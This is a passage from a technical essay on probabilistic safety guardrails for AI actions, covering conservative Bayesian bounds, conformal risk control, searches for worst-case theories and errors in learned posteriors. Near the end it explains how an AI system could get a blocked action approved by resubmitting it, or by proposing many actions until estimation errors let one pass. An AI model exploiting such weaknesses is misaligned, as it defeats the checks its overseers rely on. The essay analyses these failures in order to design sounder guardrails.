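Realizability is a very weak assumption here, because $X$ can take any value from 0 to 1. It is a stronger assumption that the trials are independent and all have the same failure probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated, which matters for a guardrail whose records depend on its own earlier decisions.

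The method can give zero confidence when the assessor's beliefs are weak. If $\theta$ is zero, the prior may put all its weight above $b$, so the lowest confidence is zero after any number of successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends a zero of this kind on the grounds that it shows which unfavourable claims the assessor's beliefs and evidence can't rule out. That is a good answer for an assessor, who can look for more evidence, but a guardrail deciding about an untried drug has no trials to use, so the method can only return the belief that someone supplied.

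The same paper describes a finding by Littlewood and Wright (1997) about software that fails a test and is then repaired. Counting both the failure and the earlier successes, and assuming that the repair changed nothing, is more conservative than ignoring the earlier record and restarting the tests. Discarding evidence can therefore make an estimate less conservative. Softening a posterior carries the same risk, because it discounts records of harm as much as records of safety.

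### Hypotheses that leave things open

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes for each action. It counts as true if the actual distribution is always in the set, and that distribution may change each time, even adversarially. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot, for which fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well but only a set of distributions can describe what people do.

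In the rare-harm example, one such hypothesis is that the rate of harm is between 0.0005 and 0.002 and that the coin may have any bias. This hypothesis is true, although it predicts nothing about the coin. A list can therefore contain a true hypothesis without containing a complete description of the world.

The learner evaluates each action by its lowest expected reward under the hypothesis, which is the maxmin rule. Its regret over $T$ rounds compares its rewards with the best reward that a true hypothesis $M$ guarantees:

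$$T \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

A set of distributions has no single likelihood, so Bayes' rule can't weigh these hypotheses directly. Appel and Kosoy use a simulated prediction market instead. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits on average when the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction is far outside the hypothesis's set. The market's predictions are chosen to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit without limit. The predictions must therefore end up close to the set of any true hypothesis. For $N$ hypotheses, the squared Hellinger distances between the predictions and a true hypothesis's set add up to at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each distance is at most 1. With 1,024 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the total is about 10.6, however long the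 learner runs.

From this, Appel and Kosoy derive regret bounds that grow as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. One covers robust linear bandits, in which linear equations connect the learner's action to the possible outcomes. Another covers repeated episodes of a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities may vary within sets. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the regret bound over $T$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound is 10 times as large and the earlier one about 22 times.

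These results do not come with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case of the linear problem. Its regret is again of order $\sqrt{T}$, which they show is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so those probably have no efficient algorithm.

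A low regret doesn't guarantee a low probability of harm. If each harm reduces the reward by one unit, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ allows about 100 extra harms in 10,000 actions. The learner may also seek out the actions that a guardrail would block. A simplified version of the algorithm in Kosoy and Pathak begins by looking for an action whose outcome it can't yet predict, and tries it to learn more. Although it assumes the worst about what a hypothesis leaves open, it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. On the ward, such a learner would experiment with untried drugs.

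Traps are a problem here too. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple example with two possible environments, in which the first move permanently determines the outcome and the right move in one environment is the wrong move in the other.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent and tested it on a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays out with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first arm also occasionally loses 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for either case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

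| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the damage from a badly wrong prior, but its regret is about 100 times higher in mostly safe worlds. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the true theory is missing, because both agents consider safe and risky worlds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are linear in time, so the bounds don't show that the average loss per round shrinks.

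### Calibrating on past cases

Conformal risk control needs no theories. It adjusts a decision rule until the rule would have done little enough harm in past cases. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatic controllers, sets out the conditions. The past cases and the new one must be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The loss in each case must be between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the rule becomes more conservative. The most conservative setting must also meet the target.

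Let $\ell_i(k)$ be the loss in past case $i$ at setting $k$, and let $g$ be the target. The method uses the least conservative setting for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(k) + 1}{n+1} \;\le\; g.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss in the new case. With the setting chosen this way, the expected loss in the new case is at most $g$.

Suppose a hospital has records of 999 patients who took the drug, and a program that gives each patient a risk score. The guardrail refuses the drug if the score is above a cut-off. For a target of 0.01, at most nine of the patients who reacted may have scores at or below the cut-off, since $(9+1)/1{,}000 = 0.01$. The probability that the next patient receives the drug and reacts is then at most 1 per cent. This holds even if the scores do not predict reactions, although the guardrail may then refuse many more patients.

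The guarantee is an average over patients, so it has the same weakness as the posterior average. On the ward, the guardrail would usually allow the drug even for patients with the rare condition. The corrected average also can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$ with $n$ past cases, unless the method makes an exception for refusing everything. Without that exception, meeting a target of one in a million takes at least 999,999 past cases.

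An AI system that chooses actions creates a further problem, because its choices change which cases arise. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this by starting from a policy $\pi_0$ that people already know to be safe. They limit how much more probable any action may become under a new policy $\pi$. The expected loss under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\ell\right].$$

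If the ratio never exceeds $\beta$, the new policy can do at most $\beta$ times as much harm on average as the safe one. For example, if the safe policy harms one patient in 1,000 and $\beta$ is 5, the new policy harms at most five in 1,000.

This limit is often too pessimistic, so Prinster and colleagues use data from the safe policy to find how large $\beta$ can be. Their method starts with the most cautious candidate policies and accepts a less cautious one only if all the candidates up to that point meet the target, with a correction for limited data. Estimating every candidate's risk and picking the least cautious one that looks safe would favour candidates whose risk the data happen to underestimate. The guarantee applies to a finite number of cases, but it assumes that the environment doesn't change. Their proof for losses that can rise and fall also requires the calibration to be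 stable when the data change slightly.

In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on impossible designs. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate mobile phones, keeping the rate of harmful actions within a limit the user sets.

A safe policy has much the same role here as a mentor, and the same limits. If doctors never give a certain drug, its probability under the safe policy is zero, so the new policy cannot give it for any finite $\beta$.

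### Theories of part of the world

The partial explanations that Bengio and colleagues hope to use would also save computation, because a theory that explains all the data will usually be too large for a guardrail to search through while an AI system waits to act. But they don't define a partial theory or prove any theorem about one.

One obstacle is how to weigh such theories. A theory might consist only of the claim that a drug is dangerous for patients with a certain gene. It gives no probability for the result of a blood test, so Bayes' rule lacks the likelihood needed to update the theory's weight after the test.

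The martingale proof for sequential data covers the special case where each partial theory gives only the probability of harm from an action, given the context and everything observed so far, and someone accurately records whether harm occurred. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to this record, and ignores all other observations when updating the weights. If one theory's harm probabilities are right, the true probabilities cancel in the proof as before. That theory's weight then has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior, and the strong bound follows.

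This solves the problem in the rare-harm example, because the coin no longer counts. With equal priors, 1,000 observations with no harm give odds of only 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, while 1,000 with one case of harm give odds of 37 to 1 in favour of B. B stays in the plausible set in both cases, so the worst-case estimate remains at the true rate of 0.001.

The special case still needs a theory with exactly the right probability of harm in every context. It also can't rule out unlikely stories about untried actions, because there are no records of those actions to use as evidence against the stories. The cautious stories that Bengio and colleagues have in mind would assume even less, since they might describe one way for things to go wrong and leave everything else unspecified. A set-valued hypothesis can express such a story, but the theorems in Appel and Kosoy bound the reward lost over many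 rounds, not the probability that the next action does harm.

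## Searching for the plausible theory that predicts most harm

Even with a good list of theories, the strong bound is useful only if the guardrail can find the most pessimistic plausible one. For an action in context $x$, it has to solve

$$\max_i \; P(H=1 \mid x, \tau_i, D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad i \in I^\alpha.$$

On the ward, this means comparing three numbers. When the list of theories is too long for a computer to go through, the guardrail has to search it for the most pessimistic plausible theory, and repeat the search for each proposed action while the AI system waits. Although the posterior is the same for every action, the most pessimistic theory can change, because a theory that predicts disaster from one drug may predict no harm from another.

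### Why random draws miss it

When a posterior covers too many theories to list, statisticians usually sample theories at random, in proportion to their posterior probability. The probability that $n$ independent draws all miss a theory with posterior probability $w$ is $(1-w)^n$.

| Posterior of the theory | Probability that 1,000 draws miss it | Draws needed to find it with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
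| 0.005 | 0.007 | 600 |
| 0.0005 | 0.61 | 6,000 |
| $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | almost 1 | 60 billion |

The second row is the floor for a true theory with a prior of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$. The third is roughly the floor for a true theory of 30 bits.

Missing such a theory hardly changes a posterior average, but it can lower the maximum from 1 to almost 0.

Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior. One reason is that an approximate posterior can be almost perfect overall and still give no weight to the plausible theory that predicts most harm. Another is that membership in the set depends on the combined posterior of all higher-ranked theories, so the guardrail has to account for those too. Overlooking some of them is safe, because the running total is then too small and the remaining theories look more plausible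 than they are, but overlooking the pessimistic theory can make the estimate of harm too low.

### Drawing theories as if harm had occurred

Bengio and colleagues leave the search as an open problem, but they and Bengio's posts suggest a method. It starts by drawing theories from the posterior they would have if the action had caused harm:

$$P(\tau \mid H=1, x, D) = P(\tau \mid D)\;\frac{P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)}{P(H=1 \mid x, D)}.$$

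This multiplies each theory's weight by the ratio of its harm probability to the posterior average. For T and the drug on the ward, the factor is $0.9/0.0056$, or about 161, so the chance of finding T in a single draw rises from 1 in 200 to about 4 in 5. If a theory with a posterior of 0.0005 also predicted harm with probability 0.9, and the average were the same, finding it with probability 0.95 would take about 36 draws instead of 6,000.

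The gain can be larger when the average probability of harm is lower. If the average is 0.1, conditioning can't raise any theory's weight more than tenfold. If it is one in a billion, the limit is a factor of a billion, so the method is most promising for catastrophes that are very unlikely under most theories.

The next step is to lower the *temperature*, which means raising each weight to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling. Temperatures below 1 increase large weights relative to small ones, so the draws concentrate at the maximum.

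| Theory | Posterior | Given harm | Given harm, temperature 0.5 | Given harm, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.161 | 0.038 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| T | 0.005 | 0.805 | 0.960 | 0.9997 |

A search that starts cold can get stuck at a theory that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Annealing* reduces this risk by starting warm and cooling gradually. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have used such techniques for decades on optimisation problems with many local maxima.

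However, the draws concentrate on the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. This is the theory the product rule uses, and it may not be the most pessimistic one in the plausible set. For the second drug in the discussion of i.i.d. data, B's product was slightly higher than T's, although T predicted far more harm. Conditioning on harm raises T's weight from 0.05 to 0.49, but cooling to a temperature of 0.01 then reduces it to 0.004.

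A guardrail that uses the strong bound should therefore cool only the harm probability, not the posterior. In this example, squaring the harm probabilities gives T a weight of 0.94. The guardrail can then discard draws outside the plausible set and keep the highest harm probability among the rest.

All this assumes that the guardrail can draw from the conditional distribution. A crude way to do this is to draw a theory from the ordinary posterior, simulate the action under it, and keep the theory if harm occurs. On the ward, only one simulated dose in 179 does harm, so this takes as much work as before.

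Bengio and colleagues propose *amortized inference* instead. Before the guardrail goes into use, developers train a neural network to take a context and an action and directly produce theories, each with a probability proportional to prior times likelihood times harm probability. A computer can calculate this product for any given theory without knowing the others. Training takes a lot of computation, but developers do it only once, and the network can then produce theories for actions that were not in its training data.

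Bengio adds that the system could spend more computing time on a difficult case, as the Go program AlphaGo does when it searches ahead to refine its network's first guess. The guardrail could also put a confidence interval around its estimate and use the more cautious end. But if the network has wrongly learned to give a theory a near-zero probability, it will almost never sample that theory, however long it runs.

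### Proving that no such theory exists

Bengio considers a mathematical proof even better. In his February 2024 post, he suggests that a neural network could construct a *branch-and-bound certificate* of the maximum probability of harm. He credits this approach to his collaborator David Dalrymple, who planned to explore it in a research programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency.

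Branch and bound divides the theories into groups and, for each group, calculates a limit that no member can exceed. It discards the whole group if the limit is low enough. Otherwise, it splits the group and repeats the calculation on the parts.

In the exploding bandit, for example, there are 1,024 theories about which features raise the reward. Suppose rewards above 4 cause an explosion and an arm has five features. The probability of an explosion is 0.023 if two of them raise the reward and 0.16 if three do. With $C = 0.1$, the guardrail can allow the arm only if, under every plausible theory, at most two of the arm's features raise the reward.

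- In one group of 128 theories, the arm's first three features don't pay. At most two can then pay, so the probability of harm is at most 0.023, and the procedure discards the group without looking at any data.
- In another group of 128, the first three features all pay, so every theory in it condemns the arm. The procedure now needs a limit on posteriors. If the rewards so far are so improbable under all these theories that none can be plausible, it discards this group as well. If not, it splits the group by another feature.

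The procedure ends when it has discarded every group or found a plausible theory that predicts too much harm from the arm. If it has discarded every group, the list of groups and limits is the certificate. A simple program can check that the groups cover every theory and that each limit is correct, so nobody has to trust the network that produced the list.

Good limits are hard to find. If they are loose, the procedure has to split almost every group, and the number of groups grows exponentially. Theories that are arbitrary computer programs are particularly hard to group, because two programs with the same first thousand lines can make opposite predictions. Even with good limits, a certificate covers only the theories on the list.

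### Exact answers for simple models

Researchers in other fields already solve versions of this problem. Biologists who model chemical reactions in cells, for instance, often have many unknown reaction rates and few measurements, and want to know the full range of predictions that fit the data. Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, argue that sampling can hardly ever be guaranteed to cover that range, because nobody can densely sample a space with many dimensions.

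They turn the problem around. They fix a value $z$ for the prediction and look for the parameters that fit the data best while still predicting $z$:

$$\text{PPL}(z) = \max_{\theta \,:\, F(\theta) = z} \; \ln P(D \mid \theta).$$

Here $F(\theta)$ is the prediction that parameters $\theta$ give. Repeating this for different values of $z$ gives the *prediction profile likelihood*, and the values of $z$ that fit well enough form a confidence interval. *Integration based profile likelihood calculation for PDE constrained parameter estimation problems* (2016) explains that this is the same interval we would get by finding every set of parameters that fits well enough and noting what each predicts. The interval's upper end is therefore the highest prediction that any plausible theory makes.

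Kreutz and colleagues tried the method on a simulated chain of proteins that carries signals inside cells. The model has 14 unknown parameters, and they fitted it to 33 measurements with a typical error of 10 units. Some predictions were quite precise, with 90 per cent intervals less than 40 units wide, but the interval for one protein reached a width of 176 units. In a smaller model of two reactions, they generated 100 datasets and checked nine predictions. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, or slightly more often.

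A guardrail can use the same reversal with only one value, $C$. It searches for the most probable theory that puts the probability of harm above $C$ and checks whether that theory is plausible. If it isn't, no other theory above $C$ is plausible either, because a theory's share of the running total never increases further down the ranking. On the ward, with $C = 0.01$, the search returns T, which has a posterior of 0.005.

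The intervals of Kreutz and colleagues are valid for one prediction at a time. Only the plausibility threshold $\alpha$ gives a guarantee that covers every action at once, so a guardrail would have to keep $\alpha$ rather than use their threshold. The method also relies on an optimiser to find the best fit, and the optimiser can fail if the fit has several local maxima.

Machine-learning researchers study a similar set, the *Rashomon set*, which contains all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) define a person's *viable prediction range* as the lowest and highest risk that any model in this set gives them. To estimate it, they refit the model for each person and each of 11 target risks, requiring it to give that person at least (or at most) the target risk. They then keep the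 refitted models that perform nearly as well as the best one.

They applied this to seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. The table gives results for three of them, where a model counts as competing if its average loss is at most 0.01 above the minimum.

| Prediction | Cases where some competing model changes the risk by at least 20 percentage points | Largest share of cases that any single competing model changes this much |
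|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For sleep apnoea, almost every patient gets a very different risk estimate from at least one competing model, but no single model gives very different estimates for more than 1.2 per cent of patients. A guardrail therefore can't use one pessimistic theory, chosen in advance, for every action.

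These models are linear and the loss is convex, so a refit cannot get stuck at a false maximum. A coarse grid of target risks can still miss the ends of the range, which makes the estimated range too narrow but never too wide. For the last column, Watson-Daniels and colleagues use branch and bound, which finds the true maximum. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) likewise uses integer programming to cover every competing classifier. It warns that replacing the error rate with a more convenient loss can give an answer that is too high or too low.

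For a linear model fitted by least squares, the worst case even has a formula. The Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best coefficients $\hat w$, and if the total squared error may rise by $r$, the highest prediction for a case with features $x$ is

$$x^\top \hat w + \sqrt{\,r\; x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x\,},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the features of past cases. The second term is large when $x$ is unlike those cases.

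According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), researchers can compute complete Rashomon sets for linear models and sparse decision trees. The paper's own experiments instead use a collection of good models from several different algorithms. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes listing the whole set as intractable in general, and sampling as a way to handle larger problems without listing every model.

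A Rashomon set can also be much larger than a plausible set, because its tolerance usually applies to the average loss per case. If the loss is the negative log likelihood, a tolerance of 0.01 over 1,000 cases admits models that make the data 22,000 times less probable than the best model does. Over 10,000 cases, the factor is about $10^{43}$. With equal priors and $\alpha = 0.0005$, no theory in the plausible set can make the data more than 2,000 times less probable than the best theory does, however much data there is. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. So does the right $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ must also satisfy a condition that makes the bound valid.

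### Searching among neural networks

Listing all the settings of a large neural network's weights that fit the data well is computationally infeasible, according to *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024). Researchers commonly train several networks and compare them instead. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues argue in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) that these networks tend to be too similar, because training always picks up the features that reduce the error fastest. This method misses networks that fit the data just as well by relying on other features.

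Their method, QUAM, looks for such networks directly. It starts from a trained reference network and one new image, then does the following:

1. It changes the weights so that the network assigns the image to a particular category, with a penalty for fitting the training data worse than a set limit allows.
2. It increases the penalty in stages and records the networks it passes through.
3. It repeats the search for every other category, because searches without a target tend to end at the same solution.

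A guardrail version of this search would replace the category with harm and derive the limit on lost fit from $\alpha$. Every plausible theory has a posterior of at least $\alpha$ times that of the most probable theory, so its log posterior is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$ below that of any reference theory, or 7.6 nats for $\alpha = 0.0005$. A search with this limit would cover the entire plausible set and perhaps some theories outside it.

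Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether the resulting uncertainty measure is higher for images that a network is likely to get wrong. Each score below is the probability that the measure ranks a problematic image above an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The dropout method compares versions of one network with random parts switched off.

| Task | QUAM | Separately trained networks | Dropout |
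|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects from unknown categories | 0.753 | 0.709 | 0.680 |
| Detecting misleading photos of known categories | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.827 |
| Detecting the network's own mistakes | 0.904 | 0.780 | 0.796 |

This is good evidence that a directed search finds relevant models that sampling misses. It doesn't show that QUAM finds the most extreme ones, because each search ends at a local maximum, and in these tests QUAM changed only the last layer of the network, which excludes most possible alternatives. QUAM also needs a lot of computation, since every new image requires its own searches. Schweighofer and colleagues consider this justified when the stakes are high.

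A related method searches for one bad world model per policy instead of one per action. RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, developed for offline reinforcement learning, is a game between a policy and a model of its environment. The policy learns to earn a high return in the model. The model learns to reduce that return while still predicting the recorded data, by minimising

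$$\lambda\,V_\phi^\pi \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ln \hat T_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\big].$$

Here $V_\phi^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the model with parameters $\phi$, and $\hat T_\phi$ is the model's probability for the next state and reward. When $\lambda$ is small, the second term dominates wherever there are data, and the model can become pessimistic elsewhere.

RAMBO scored a total of 826.2 over 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 694.4 for the same method with $\lambda = 0$ and 773.0 for the best competing method. It did badly in the AntMaze tasks, scoring 67.0 against 378.0 for the best method. Rigter and colleagues picked the best of three settings, including $\lambda = 0$, for each dataset by running the policies in the test environment. When they chose the settings without such tests, the locomotion total fell to 785.5.

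In theory, the model that predicts the lowest return within a fixed distance of the best-fitting model will, with high probability, not overestimate the real return. But Rigter and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to find that model. Their algorithm replaces the fixed distance with a constant weight $\lambda$ and the exact minimum with gradient steps, so the theoretical result doesn't directly apply to the model it finds. PhyB, the 2026 method that averages over the most pessimistic of $N$ learned models, avoids this adversarial training but can only be as pessimistic as those models.

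### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds a plausible theory that gives an action an unacceptable probability of harm, the guardrail can use that theory regardless of how the search found it. The guardrail can calculate the theory's prior, likelihood and harm probability, and there is a reason to refuse the action unless enough better theories are known to exclude this one from the plausible set.

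A search that finds no plausible theory predicting high harm does not by itself show that none exists, because it may have missed one. The highest harm probability found so far is only a lower limit on the worst-case estimate, and further searching can raise it. A guardrail with little computing time will therefore tend to allow more actions than one with plenty, even if both have the same data and the same $\alpha$. Bengio's objection to testing AI systems with spot checks also applies to an incomplete search, which checks only some of the theories.

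Bengio hopes for heuristics good enough that a failed search "inspires confidence" that no such theory exists. Independent draws from the exact posterior would justify some confidence. If the true theory has a posterior of at least 0.0005, 6,000 draws include it with probability at least 0.95. When they do, the highest harm probability among the drawn theories is a valid bound. If the guardrail uses the same draws for every action, the extra chance of failure is at most 5 per cent for all the actions together. Draws from a trained network give no such assurance unless someone can show how closely the network matches the posterior.

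If the guardrail draws new theories for each proposal, an AI system could get a rejected action approved by resubmitting it. Suppose that only one plausible theory predicts enough harm to block an action, that its posterior is 0.0005, and that the guardrail makes 1,000 draws each time. The guardrail would then allow the action 61 per cent of the time on a single submission, and about 94 per cent of the time if the AI system could submit it up to three times. The guardrail can prevent this by storing every such theory it finds and checking the stored theories first for each new proposal.

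## Errors in a learned posterior

The theorems assume that the guardrail knows the exact posterior probability of every theory, but in practice it would probably rely on a neural network that approximates these probabilities. If the approximation is wrong, even a perfect search gives a wrong answer. Bengio's February 2024 post divides the network's possible errors into three kinds, which affect the worst-case estimate differently.

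| Error | What the network does | Effect on the worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing theory | Gives almost no weight to a theory that the data support | Can be far too low |
| Spurious theory | Gives substantial weight to a theory that the data don't support | Usually the same or higher |
| Inaccurate weights | Has the right theories but slightly wrong weights | Can be too low, but a lower cut-off corrects this |

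### Inaccurate weights

Write $w(\tau)$ for the exact posterior of a theory and $q(\tau)$ for the weight that the network gives it. Suppose that every $q(\tau)$ is within a factor $r$ of $w(\tau)$, and that the guardrail uses a plain cut-off, consulting every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$. If the true theory meets this cut-off, then

$$q(\tau^*) \;\ge\; \frac{w(\tau^*)}{r} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{r}.$$

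Dividing the cut-off by $r$ therefore keeps the true theory in the set, and the strong bound holds with the same failure probability $\delta$.

On the ward, T has an exact posterior of 0.005 after one positive test, and the operator has set the cut-off $\alpha$ at 0.00095. If the network gives T a weight of only 0.0008, T is excluded and the estimate for the drug falls from 0.9 to 0.002. An operator who knows that the weights are right to within a factor of 10 would lower $\alpha$ to 0.000095, and T would be included.

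The correction adds some overcaution. Because the network may also overrate a theory by a factor of $r$, the set can include theories with an exact posterior as low as $\alpha/r^2$. In the earlier example of a 30-bit true theory, with exact weights, the set includes rival theories with exceptions of up to 33 bits. With $r = 10$, the limit rises to at most 39 bits.

The same correction works for Bengio and colleagues' own rule, which compares each weight with a running total, as long as the network's weights sum to one. If each theory's harm probability may also be wrong by a factor of up to $s$, multiplying the highest one by $s$ restores the bound. The product rule needs a larger correction. After time $N$, its estimate can be too low by a factor of up to $r^2$, since the network's weight may be too low for the true theory and too high for the chosen one.

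Finding $r$ is the hard part. Bengio suggests using the network's training errors to put confidence intervals around its probabilities. But training errors are usually averages over many theories, while the bound depends on the error for one theory that nobody can identify.

If the network writes its theories out in full, the guardrail doesn't have to rely on the weights the network assigns them. It can compute each theory's weight by multiplying its prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products over all theories found so far. The sum leaves out any theory the network hasn't proposed, so it is too small and the resulting weights are too high. This error can add caution, but it can't push the true theory below the cut-off if the network has proposed that theory.

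### Spurious theories

Adding a theory to the plausible set never lowers the maximum probability of harm across the set, so Bengio doesn't worry much about spurious theories on their own. They may lead the guardrail to refuse a safe action, but the maximum still takes the true theory into account. They are also fairly easy to find, because developers can draw theories from the network and check them against the data. Developers can then train the network to stop producing the ones that fail.

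But the weights sum to one, so a spurious theory reduces the weight of the others. If its weight is 0.9, T's weight falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, below the cut-off of 0.00095. To keep T, the operator would have to lower the cut-off to 0.0005 or less.

The other estimates are more fragile. Suppose the spurious theory gives the drug a harm probability of 0.001. The posterior average then falls from 0.0056 to about 0.0015. The product rule selects the spurious theory because its product, 0.0009, is twice T's, so the rule's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.001.

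### Missing theories

Bengio considers missing theories the serious danger because they can make the guardrail confidently wrong about harm. If the network gives T a weight of $10^{-12}$ and the cut-off is 0.00095, keeping T in the set would take a correction factor of about 950 million, and the resulting cut-off would let in almost any theory about the drug. No correction factor can keep T in the set if its weight is exactly zero.

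The operator wouldn't know that a correction was necessary, either, because draws from the network would almost never include T. Training can overlook the gap for the same reason. If the network drops T and shares out its weight between A and B in proportion, the relative entropy from the network's weights to the exact ones is

$$D(q \,\|\, w) = \ln\frac{1}{0.995} \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}.$$

This measure averages the error over theories drawn from the network, so it leaves out T. The reverse measure, $D(w \,\|\, q)$, averages over the exact posterior and is infinite. If a training method reduces only the first measure, a network without T will score as almost perfect, even though its worst-case estimate for the drug is 0.002 instead of 0.9.

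### Exploration and human theories

The first of Bengio's two proposed remedies is to train the network on theories that it wouldn't propose itself. A more exploratory generator suggests these theories, perhaps where there are clues that something is missing. Developers can then measure how far the network underrates a suggested theory and correct the network. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where programs try unfamiliar actions to learn about them. Here the generator explores theories instead, so nobody has to try a dangerous action. The remedy helps only with theories that the generator suggests, and a generator that picked 30-bit theories at random would suggest any given one about once in a billion attempts.

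The second remedy is to give the network every theory that people have written down, especially in the scientific literature, and discard those that conflict with the data. These theories would also tend to have higher priors than new ones, because a short reference can replace a long description. Identifying one entry out of ten million takes about 23 bits, however long the entry is. Bengio hopes for an approximate guarantee that the network misses only theories that humans have missed too, so that the guardrail would predict any harm that someone could predict from a plausible published theory.

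For this to work, the network has to translate human theories into its own language and back with little loss, and Bengio suggests training it to do so. Most published theories cover only part of the world, so the guardrail would also have to weigh partial theories, which is an unsolved problem.

Bengio also assumes that the same network proposes actions and checks them, so a theory missing from one task is missing from the other. Such a system couldn't deliberately exploit a danger that its guardrail had missed, though it could still do harm by accident. But according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to first use its guardrail to evaluate actions by other developers' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Those systems may have learned things about the world that the guardrail has not.

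Bengio argues for both remedies but doesn't test them. The exploding bandit can't test them either, because a computer calculates its posterior exactly. QUAM, the directed search among neural networks, detected a network's mistakes better than separately trained networks did, which offers some indirect support for exploration. But those tests used image classifiers for which nobody knew the exact posterior, so they can't show how many plausible theories the search missed.

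### Choosing the lowest of many estimates

The sequential bound has one failure probability for all actions if the posterior is exact. A neural network that approximates the posterior can make a separate error for each action, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one action also depends on how many actions the AI system considers.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, each with a true harm probability of 0.05. The estimates err independently, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true value. About two thirds of the estimates are then between 0.03 and 0.08, which seems quite accurate. But the lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate is about

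$$0.05 \times e^{-3.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.01.$$

| Actions considered | Typical lowest estimate | Chance that at least one is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 99.8% |

This can happen even if the AI system has no information about the guardrail, as long as it keeps proposing actions until one passes. With a rejection threshold of 0.01, an operator might expect ten accepted actions to carry a total risk of at most 10 per cent. If they all passed because of such errors, the actual risk is about 40 per cent.

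A stricter threshold can compensate for these errors. For 1,000 actions, dividing the threshold by 7 leaves at most a 5 per cent chance that any action with a true risk above 0.01 passes. The factor depends heavily on the size of the errors, and would be about 49 if their standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5. It also depends on the errors being normally distributed far into the tail, where developers have the least data.

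Several networks with independent errors would help more. Averaging the logarithms of four estimates for each action would raise the typical lowest estimate from 0.010 to 0.022, and taking the highest of the four would raise it to 0.031. But separately trained networks tend to make similar mistakes. If all four have missed the same theory, they will underestimate the probability of harm for every action that only this theory predicts to be harmful.

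### A predictor that approximates the average

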